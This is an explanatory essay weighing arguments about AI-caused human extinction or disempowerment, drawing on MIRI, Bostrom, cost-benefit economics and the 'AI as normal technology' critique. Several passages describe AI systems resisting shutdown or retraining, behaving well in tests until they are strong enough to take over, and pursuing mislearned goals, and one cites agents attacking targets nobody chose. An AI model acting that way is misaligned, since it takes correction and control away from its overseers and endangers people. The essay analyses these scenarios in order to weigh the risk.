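# How much weight human extinction or replacement by AI deserves in present life

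## What the question is and how it arose

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and some philosophers who study it, think it could cause human extinction or take over the position humans now hold in the world. Even for someone who agrees with them, it is unclear how this should affect decisions such as whether to begin a long degree, have a child, pay into a pension, change jobs or vote on different grounds. Some people think the prospect should change most of these decisions. Others think it should change almost none, though the two groups sometimes agree about the danger.

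Arguments about human extinction or replacement by AI often treat three questions as one: whether it is likely, whether it would be bad, and whether it should guide what anyone does now. Answering one does not settle the others. A person who puts the probability at one in two may change nothing, because nothing they could do would alter it. Another may give up a career because of the risk even at odds of one in a thousand, since the loss would be so large. Someone who would be glad to see machines inherit the world can accept the highest estimates of the probability and still deny that the outcome would be bad.

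In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and if "our actions" can make that probability significantly greater or smaller. By this test, a danger that nobody can affect deserves less of anyone's time. But "our" refers here to the whole species, and a nurse or a bus driver may reasonably wonder how much their own actions can change the probability.

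### What would count as the end

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Replacement means that AI systems take the place of humans as the beings that run and inhabit the world, whether they kill people, people die out, or people live on at the margins. Replacement can therefore happen while humans survive, and a large enough asteroid would cause extinction without replacement. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so the risk of an AI takeover that left everyone alive could still count.

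In the most familiar scenario, AI systems kill people. It usually starts with a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. In Bostrom's version, the builders make a mistake in the goals they give the system. For example, they tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This can happen without malice if the system has a goal for which people's atoms are useful and enough power that nobody can stop it.

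Humanity could also die out without anyone being killed, in little more than a century, if everyone stopped having children. Or people could merge with their machines, through implants and biological re-engineering, until their descendants no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*. In 2002, Bostrom thought a gradual loss of fertility was too unlikely a cause of global disaster to include in his list. He did not treat merging as a disaster in itself, and one of his categories of catastrophe, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but humanity never becomes posthuman.

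Another possibility is gradual disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen in a 2025 paper of that name. Companies hand work to AI systems that do it more cheaply, governments hand over administration, and people get more of their culture and companionship from machines. No single step looks like a coup, but each makes states and firms less dependent on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That dependence is part of why states and firms have had to take account of people. People might end up comfortable or destitute, but they would no longer have the power to decide which.

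In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) described a milder danger related to this. People who let algorithms decide about hiring, lending and what to watch slowly get worse at making such decisions themselves, and the species survives in a poorer form. He considered this the real danger and dismissed the extinction scenarios as science fiction, partly because the AI of 2023 carried out specific tasks and had little autonomous access to critical infrastructure. That part of his case has held up poorly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites an incident in which a swarm of a rival company's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt, and the episode is a long way from extinction, but it means we can no longer take comfort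 in the idea that AI systems only do the narrow tasks they are given. Eisikovits's worry about judgment doesn't depend on that idea.

What a person means by "human" determines which of these outcomes they would call human extinction. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, separates "terminal extinction", in which the species disappears entirely and forever, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no worthy successors. Two people could promise to help avoid human extinction and mean different things. One might mean terminal extinction, while the other means final extinction and regards intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. If machines replaced every living person next century, the first would think they had failed, but the second might think their plan had worked.

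Torres argued in Salon (2023) that most people take "human extinction" to mean the disappearance of the species, while adherents of a cluster of futurist outlooks, including transhumanism, mean something else. Torres is a severe critic of those outlooks, but the definition of existential risk given by Bostrom, one of their adherents, supports the claim to some extent. He defines it as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", without mentioning *Homo sapiens*. The first half of this definition does not strictly fit his own example of a machine that dismantles the solar system to do calculations, because the machine originated on Earth and is presumably intelligent. On his terms, the case must be a catastrophe because of the wasted potential.

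Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, examines what the word means through cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives but humanity arguably does not. In one, a virus takes away people's ability to reason. In a variant, they become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. Either way, they live on without complex language, art or science. In another case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but cannot rebuild the population. She suspects that most people would say humanity had ended in such cases, and concludes that the word must cover some of what humans can do and have done, as well as human bodies.

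This is a philosopher's guess about other people's reactions, and it can be disputed. Losing the power of reason might be terrible for humanity without ending it. Finneron-Burns also recognises that if humanity consists in its abilities, it could continue with no humans at all. Anyone who says that a species of idle, powerless people would no longer be humanity therefore helps the case for AI successors, because the machines might have the abilities those people lack. Someone who cares about these particular people and their children will probably want to use "humanity" in its biological sense, and will need another way to explain what is wrong with a comfortable life under machine rule.

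### How people came to think it possible

For most of Western history, hardly anyone thought humanity could end, so hardly anyone could have asked whether its end should affect their plans. Torres's Salon article *We’re all gonna die!* traces how this changed. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of marine fossils on Malta and Paros and inferred that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. He thought each wet phase destroyed all human life, but that humans always returned. Christians later ruled out even a temporary disappearance, because they believed that every soul was immortal and that God's plan included people to the end. Many educated people also believed that no link in the great chain of created beings could go missing, until Georges Cuvier and other naturalists showed in the early nineteenth century that species do die out.

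Writers were imagining human extinction by the early nineteenth century. Lord Byron's poem *Darkness* (1816), written during the sunless summer after the eruption of Mount Tambora, describes a world without people. Ten years later his friend Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel in which a plague leaves one survivor. Neither work was based on a scientific theory. In the 1850s, physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics and saw that it implied the Sun would die and the Earth would freeze. They thought this was tens of millions of years away, and an end so remote, even if certain, gave people a reason for melancholy but hardly any reason to change their plans. Bertrand Russell, for example, lamented in 1903 that all human achievement would end beneath the debris of a ruined universe, but he worked on logic and politics for more than sixty years afterward.

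According to Torres, the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 caused surprisingly little fear of extinction, because people thought of the atomic bomb as a larger version of weapons they already knew. That changed in 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with two and a half times the expected force, and instruments detected its radioactive particles in India, Europe and North America. That December Russell told a radio audience of about eight million that a war with many such bombs would mean "universal death". Two years later the philosopher Günther Anders wrote that humanity had become "killable". This end could come much sooner than the death of the Sun, and people could choose whether to cause it, so it made sense to ask what a citizen, a physicist or a president ought to do.

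Other dangers joined the list over the following decades, including engineered pathogens, asteroids and "ultra-intelligent" machines. Bostrom's 2002 paper grouped them under the heading of existential risk. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden ways for intelligent life to end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humans might unknowingly be living in. He offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion and gave no figures for it.

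The threshold he set has mattered more than the ranking. To count as existential, a disaster had to be global and terminal. This excluded the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, which he considered tragic for those affected but, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, attacks this threshold as callous and as a poor measure, since it excludes genocide by definition. The chapter cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already been through much of what others now dread, including the collapse of ecosystems and cultures.

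Bostrom had said plainly that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, so the charge of callousness is partly about tone. The more serious objection is that sorting disasters by whether the species recovers does not show which deserve attention first. That requires a further premise, that the survival of the species matters more than the survival of a people, and many thoughtful readers will not accept it.

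In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from A.I." should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eisikovits notes that the signatories included the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whom journalists call godfathers of AI. The statement's brevity probably helped it attract signatures, because people could sign without agreeing on a probability, a mechanism or a definition of extinction. It contains no guidance for private individuals. It is good evidence that the heads of the leading companies were willing to treat the danger as real in public, but it provides little evidence of anything more specific.

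In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) calls what changed over these two centuries the "existential mood", meaning the answers people in a given period take for granted about whether humanity can end, how likely that is, how soon it could happen and by what means. Medieval Europeans assumed that humanity could not end. Late Victorian intellectuals thought extinction was certain but distant, and two generations later, during the Cold War, people thought it could happen within a week. Torres says the present mood includes the belief that the twenty-first century will be more dangerous than the twentieth.

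Most of the evidence for the older moods comes from what philosophers, scientists and novelists wrote, and Torres allows that the late Victorian gloom may have been more a part of intellectual culture than of society at large. Surveys give more direct evidence of present attitudes, and one found that 55 percent of respondents were somewhat or very worried that advanced AI could threaten the existence of the human race. But the questions on Torres's list cover only whether, when and how humanity might end. People who agree on all the answers can still disagree about how bad that end would be, or about whether to do anything differently now.

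### Why it became a public question

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had warned about superintelligence for years, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Both men also said that current models pose no threat of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, but this qualification received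 less attention than the warning. Within days Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, though he still rejected a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. By the end of September, a local television station was asking two therapists how viewers should live with such forecasts. One of them said in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that concern was reasonable, but that letting it consume you and dictate the choices you make today was another matter.

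## The view that it belongs among the first priorities

David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote in an essay on coping with the age of AI that reducing the risk of extinction ought to be "an overriding priority", because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, but someone with a far lower estimate can still put AI near the top of their priorities.

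There are two separate arguments for treating human extinction or replacement by AI as one of the first priorities. One starts from a small probability and counts only the lives of people now alive. The other, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. A reader who rejects the second argument still has to answer the first, which is more modest. The two also lead to different advice.

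### A small chance of killing everyone

Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number who would die, is 80 million. In this example either everyone dies or no one does, but the expected number is useful for comparing the danger with others. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, fewer than the expected deaths from a 1 percent chance of extinction. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected number would still be 8 million.

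Someone who distrusts expected values for events that happen at most once can instead consider the risk to one person. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their figure rests on disputed estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which AI is the largest of the three dangers. But if it is even roughly right, most people do more about the smaller risk, by wearing seat belts and buying cars with airbags.

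Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk. Economists estimate how much people will pay to reduce their own risk by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, and at how much extra they earn for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of any particular person's life. The $10 million in this example is close to the $11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021 to decide which safety measures were worth their cost.

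The method gives very large numbers when applied to extinction. At $10 million per statistical life, a measure that cuts the risk of death for each of 330 million Americans by one in a thousand prevents 330,000 deaths in expectation and is worth $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 for each American.

Shulman and Thornley make the case with more cautious figures. They consider a package of measures against all three dangers, which they think would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define such a catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population is under 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. The package would then save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's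 range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 percent a year, as though the government paid everything at the start and the benefit came only after ten years. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With the department's main figure, a 3 percent discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits exceed the cost more than twentyfold.

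Only Americans count in this sum, and about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Shulman and Thornley left out future generations on purpose. Their argument depends only on what living people would pay to stay alive, so someone who thinks that the unborn count for nothing can accept every step of it. A better-known argument, popular among longtermists (people especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well), is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Many people don't accept that this would be a loss on such a scale. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government that did accept it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to reduce the risk by a minuscule amount, and that voters would remove such a government from office.

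Of the roughly $320 billion in their itemised package, more than nine-tenths is for preventing and detecting pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A reader could therefore accept that the package as a whole is worth funding and still doubt the part about AI. But on the same cautious figures, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

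In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) does the calculation for AI alone. Using the same $10 million and a 1 percent risk, he calculates that an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove the danger, which is more than a year's output per person. His benchmark is Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up about 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity. He uses it to show that people have recently made a sacrifice of this size to avoid a smaller risk of death, without claiming that it was the right amount.

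In Jones's model, a person decides what share of income, *s*, to give up to reduce a single, one-time risk of extinction. At the best choice,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and for an average American it is about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so the person should give up a little under 2 percent of income. The baseline answer in Jones's full model is 15.8 percent of GDP, partly because the model assumes that spending is more effective. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average answer is above 8 percent, and most answers are at least 1 percent. All these figures leave out future generations.

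Besides causing a very large number of deaths, extinction differs from other disasters because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. If developers wait five years and the danger turns out to be imaginary, they lose five years of benefits and can then go ahead, but no later decision can help if they go ahead and the danger is real. Jones cites a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its harm is irreversible. Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution as long as people learn something useful while they wait.

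Bostrom objects that waiting does irreversible harm too, because people will die in the meantime. He also counts only people now alive, but he includes what they might gain from superintelligence. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it, while with it medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent.

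The objection is serious, since anyone who counts the deaths of living people on one side has to count them on the other. But the 97 percent depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at 33 percent. The formula also treats a 3 percent chance of living for fourteen centuries as better than 40 years for certain, and I doubt many parents would take that bet for their children. Bostrom calls this a very simple model, and in his later models, which allow for safety research and impatience, the best choice at high levels of risk is often to wait a few years. His argument is also much stronger against a permanent ban than against spending on safety, because money that makes a launch safer without delaying it causes none of the deaths he is worried about.

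### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think it nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argue from a high probability of extinction rather than a small one. MIRI's *The Problem* goes through their argument step by step. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current techniques and understanding. Its research leaders put the probability at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

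The argument begins with how developers make modern AI systems. They write a learning algorithm, which adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Geoffrey Hinton has compared this to designing the principle of evolution and leaving it to produce the animal. In this sense developers grow their systems rather than design them. They can observe what a system does but mostly can't say why, whereas an engineer who designs a television knows what each part is for.

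For the same reason, MIRI argues, developers can't reliably choose a system's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Shulman and Thornley describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to play a video game. The model won by getting to a coin, which during training always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still went to the right. MIRI compares training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but produced people who want sweet and fatty food. Those tastes led to good nutrition until people learned to manufacture junk food. MIRI thinks even Bostrom's 2002 scenario, in which the builders choose the wrong goal, is too optimistic, because developers don't yet know how to give a system any particular goal.

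MIRI argues that an AI system could have reason to resist its makers even without human desires. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about its opponent but responds to every obstacle by finding another way to win. Companies want AI that can carry out long projects despite surprises, which takes the same persistence. A system that persistently pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, since either would reduce the chance of the goal being achieved.

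Engineers usually deal with such problems by trial and error. MIRI thinks this would fail here, because a system with almost any goal would have reason to behave well while it was too weak to take over. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence of how it would act once it could. If the developers were wrong about a superintelligence, they would not get a second attempt.

The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone. People use land, energy and sunlight that such a system could use for something else, and they might build a rival superintelligence. Even if people posed no threat to the system, the waste heat from its industry could make the planet uninhabitable. Some people hope that it would still gain from trading with humans, as a rich country does from trading with a poor one. MIRI answers that people did not keep trading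 with horses once they had cars. It also thinks humans would lose any conflict, and asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, though MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow them down.

This is why Soares objects to the word "risk", which suggests that something might go wrong with an otherwise sound plan. He thinks extinction is what the plan leads to. In an interview for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, he put the probability of extinction above 95 percent if superintelligence is built, and compared the situation to a car speeding toward a cliff. The people in the car would shout at the driver to stop, not discuss "gravity risk". On his view, extinction can still be avoided by not building superintelligence.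 Soares was slightly more cautious when Persuasion asked him about the book's title, which he said meant that everyone's death is "the most likely outcome".

The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who study the insides of these systems have said that they don't understand how the systems work, and the coin experiment shows that a system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing in training. Neither shows that a system would learn a goal that leaves no room for living people. The comparison with evolution shows that goals can drift away from what training rewarded, but not how far, and most people who like sweet food still eat well enough to live. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and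 what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

These gaps are a good reason to doubt the 95 percent figure, but they don't make the argument irrelevant. Someone who gives it only a one in ten chance of being right would still put the chance of extinction at roughly 10 percent if anyone builds superintelligence, which is ten times the figure used in the expected-deaths argument.

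Shulman and Thornley disagree with MIRI about what would help. Shulman and Thornley want the government to pay for research on alignment and on understanding AI systems. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution in time, because too few experts can tell a good proposal from a fatal one. It wants to halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, which could take generations. Shulman and Thornley's method doesn't automatically support a halt, which would have to pass the same cost-benefit test as any other policy. They warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive living people of cures and consumer goods.

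### Whether anyone can reduce the danger

The expected-deaths argument is weakest in its step from the size of the danger to a reason to act. The figure of 80 million expected deaths measures how bad the danger is, but the value of spending a dollar or an hour on it depends on how much that reduces the danger. If astronomers found that a nearby star was about to explode and nothing could protect the Earth, 8 billion lives would be at stake, but there would be no reason to spend anything on prevention. Someone can therefore accept the 1 percent risk and the value placed on each life and still deny that AI should come first.

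In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk depends heavily on how effective the spending is. That share is roughly what people would pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk, minus a term that grows as spending becomes less effective. In his baseline, spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and the two terms are 60 percent and 20 percent of GDP. If the same sum would eliminate only a tenth of the removable risk, with the danger and the value of life unchanged, the second term rises to 100 percent and the best amount to spend is nothing. Jones says that mitigation isn't worth paying for in scenarios that combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

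Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of 0.1 points with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this "a low bar", and it may be, but the thought experiment restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is ambitious, because the package would have to remove more than a quarter of the decade's total risk, which they put at about 1.85 percent. For pandemics they can point to the record of past outbreaks and argue that their measures would be worth the money against another Covid-19, but AI has no comparable record.

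People who give AI a high priority reply that, unlike an exploding star, it is being made by identifiable people, who can slow down or stop. When Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, he assumed that the companies can choose their pace. MIRI proposes that governments build an "off switch" for advanced AI by identifying the developers, tracking the hardware and confining the most advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut it down if they decided to. Krueger, too, says that the main thing to do now is to agree on an international ban. None of these measures requires solving alignment first.

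This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done, but weaker support for the claim that a single company or country can do much. MIRI acknowledges that a cautious project can halt while less cautious ones carry on, and that AI will become more expensive to shut down as the economy comes to depend on it. It therefore thinks that action by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough. Cooperation can also change which measures are worth paying for. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

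Some routes to extinction also have no obvious person to stop. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill. In one scenario, a lethal form of gradual disempowerment, nobody does. Landowners find solar panels for machines more profitable than crops, and people without money or votes starve. An off switch would help only if governments used it early, while the machines still looked profitable. Critch and Tsimerman believe there are many solutions if people are attentive and cooperate, but they decline to propose any, because each would require someone to hold the power to prevent such an outcome, and they considered who that should be beyond the scope of their paper.

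## The view that it should not set present priorities

The most developed case against letting the risk of extinction or replacement by AI set present priorities is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think powerful technologies arrive the way MIRI's argument describes, with a superintelligence appearing before anyone has learned to control one. Other critics object to the talk of extinction itself, saying that it distracts people from harms already happening, that such alarms have always proved false, or that it serves the people who spread it.

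### Why a powerful technology might still be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to matter about as much. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

They divide the development and spread of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. Then people and organisations decide whether to use the products, and slowly rearrange their work around them. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electric power showed up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

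Building the products can also be slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which supplies better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that about 12 percent of American doctors in a 2024 survey said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

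Some who hold this view argue that slow adoption makes AI safer, because AI does good or harm when somebody puts it to use. Every earlier stage gives someone a chance to test, restrict or refuse it. When people who expected superintelligence soon asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. Someone who accepts that forecast has little reason to abandon a degree or stop saving for a pension.

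The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns control. To escape human control, AI systems must become more capable and also gain enough power to do catastrophic damage. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather withhold the power. Their methods, largely borrowed from other branches of engineering, include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the computer security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. They expect companies to want most of this anyway, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Among driverless-car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost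 its licence and then closed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would give important work to a system with a badly chosen goal. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal if it took the order literally, and its owners would shut it down long before giving it such work. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They want governments to fund research that could do the same for AI. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the loss of particular occupations are far more important than the catastrophic risks.

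### What slow adoption does not protect against

The economic half of this view has held up well so far. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the best pieces of writing he has seen about AI, and notes that employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable. But he doesn't accept the half about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to him in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to cause harm.

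Slow adoption therefore doesn't protect against a terrorist or a hostile state. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger comes from such actors. He thinks many people dismiss the risk of extinction because they find a rogue machine implausible, when the deeper problem is the power such machines would give whoever used them. Keeping AI under human control doesn't help if those humans want to kill people.

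Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. They want better defences for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They prefer this to restricting the models, because rivals can match the leading systems within months. But their reassurance about catastrophe depends on governments doing this work, and they say that American governments have done little of it so far and that the federal government isn't known for being good at it.

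A misaligned AI system might do harm even before it is adopted. The swarm of agents whose attacks Amodei cited carried them out during an evaluation, not while working for a customer. The paperclip robot is also an easy case, because its owners can see it misbehave. MIRI worries about a system that behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They may be right, but researchers at the leading companies say they don't yet understand those internals, so it is too early to rely on these methods.

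Gradual change can also be dangerous. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which people lose their influence through the slow adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market competition to keep people in charge, because uncontrolled systems fail, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lead firms to replace people with cheaper machines. Narayanan and Kapoor do call letting AI complete larger tasks by itself an "ever-present temptation". They also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is reasonable in a single essay, but it leaves a large gap in their case against expecting catastrophe.

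In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones again. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would produce a superintelligence, because a system can't remove outside obstacles, such as regulation or the need for experiments on people, by improving its own design. Still, they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs. A great deal therefore depends on how long AI remains unable to do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays includes one from August 2026, based on two case studies, titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI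 research*.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about all this, their forecast doesn't rule out a 1 percent chance of everyone dying, which is all the expected-deaths argument needs. They say that they are describing the median outcome, the one in the middle of the range they think possible, and that they haven't tried to put probabilities on the others. They would reply that nobody has good grounds for the 1 percent, but that is a different argument from the one about slow adoption. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and was glad that people were researching them. His view is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform ordinary life within a year or two, but a much weaker reason to ignore a small chance of disaster.

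### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says that the extinction scenario "risks drowning out" more sober discussion of AI. Someone can hold this view and still believe there is some danger of extinction, if they think that attention is limited and would do more good if it went to biased hiring software, misinformation or lost jobs.

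*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

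The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction. Hoes called the extinction story "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that takes the extinction risk seriously, objects to the phrase but points out that any bias she had would have run against the finding.

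If talk of extinction pushed present harms out of people's minds in any simple way, these experiments should have detected it. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. But reading a few headlines is different from living through months of coverage, and the story has since spread much further. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote a post very similar to Coxon's, but according to Fortune (2026) it drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of the number Coxon's drew.

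The experiments also measured worry, and a person can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. But a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget, so the distraction claim could be false of the public and true of Congress or funders. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari as saying that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in the leading AI companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Her remark shows that the warnings have reached legislators, but not what they would otherwise have worked on. State legislators introduced about 700 bills related to AI in 2024, the year after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the statement didn't stop them legislating, though there might have been more or fewer bills about present harms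 without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on the dangerous things a model could do, and that remarkably little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. If worries about superintelligence caused this focus, it would be a real case of displacement. But their complaint is an informed judgement, and testing it would require comparing research grants over time.

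A better argument for this view is that the remedies for different dangers conflict. Keeping the most advanced models in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate wealth and power. Spreading open models widely would strengthen defences against ordinary misuse, but it might also help a superintelligence escape control, if one is possible. People have to choose between these policies, however little attention they can spare. The right choice depends partly on how likely each danger is, so the conflict is not a reason to stop asking about extinction.

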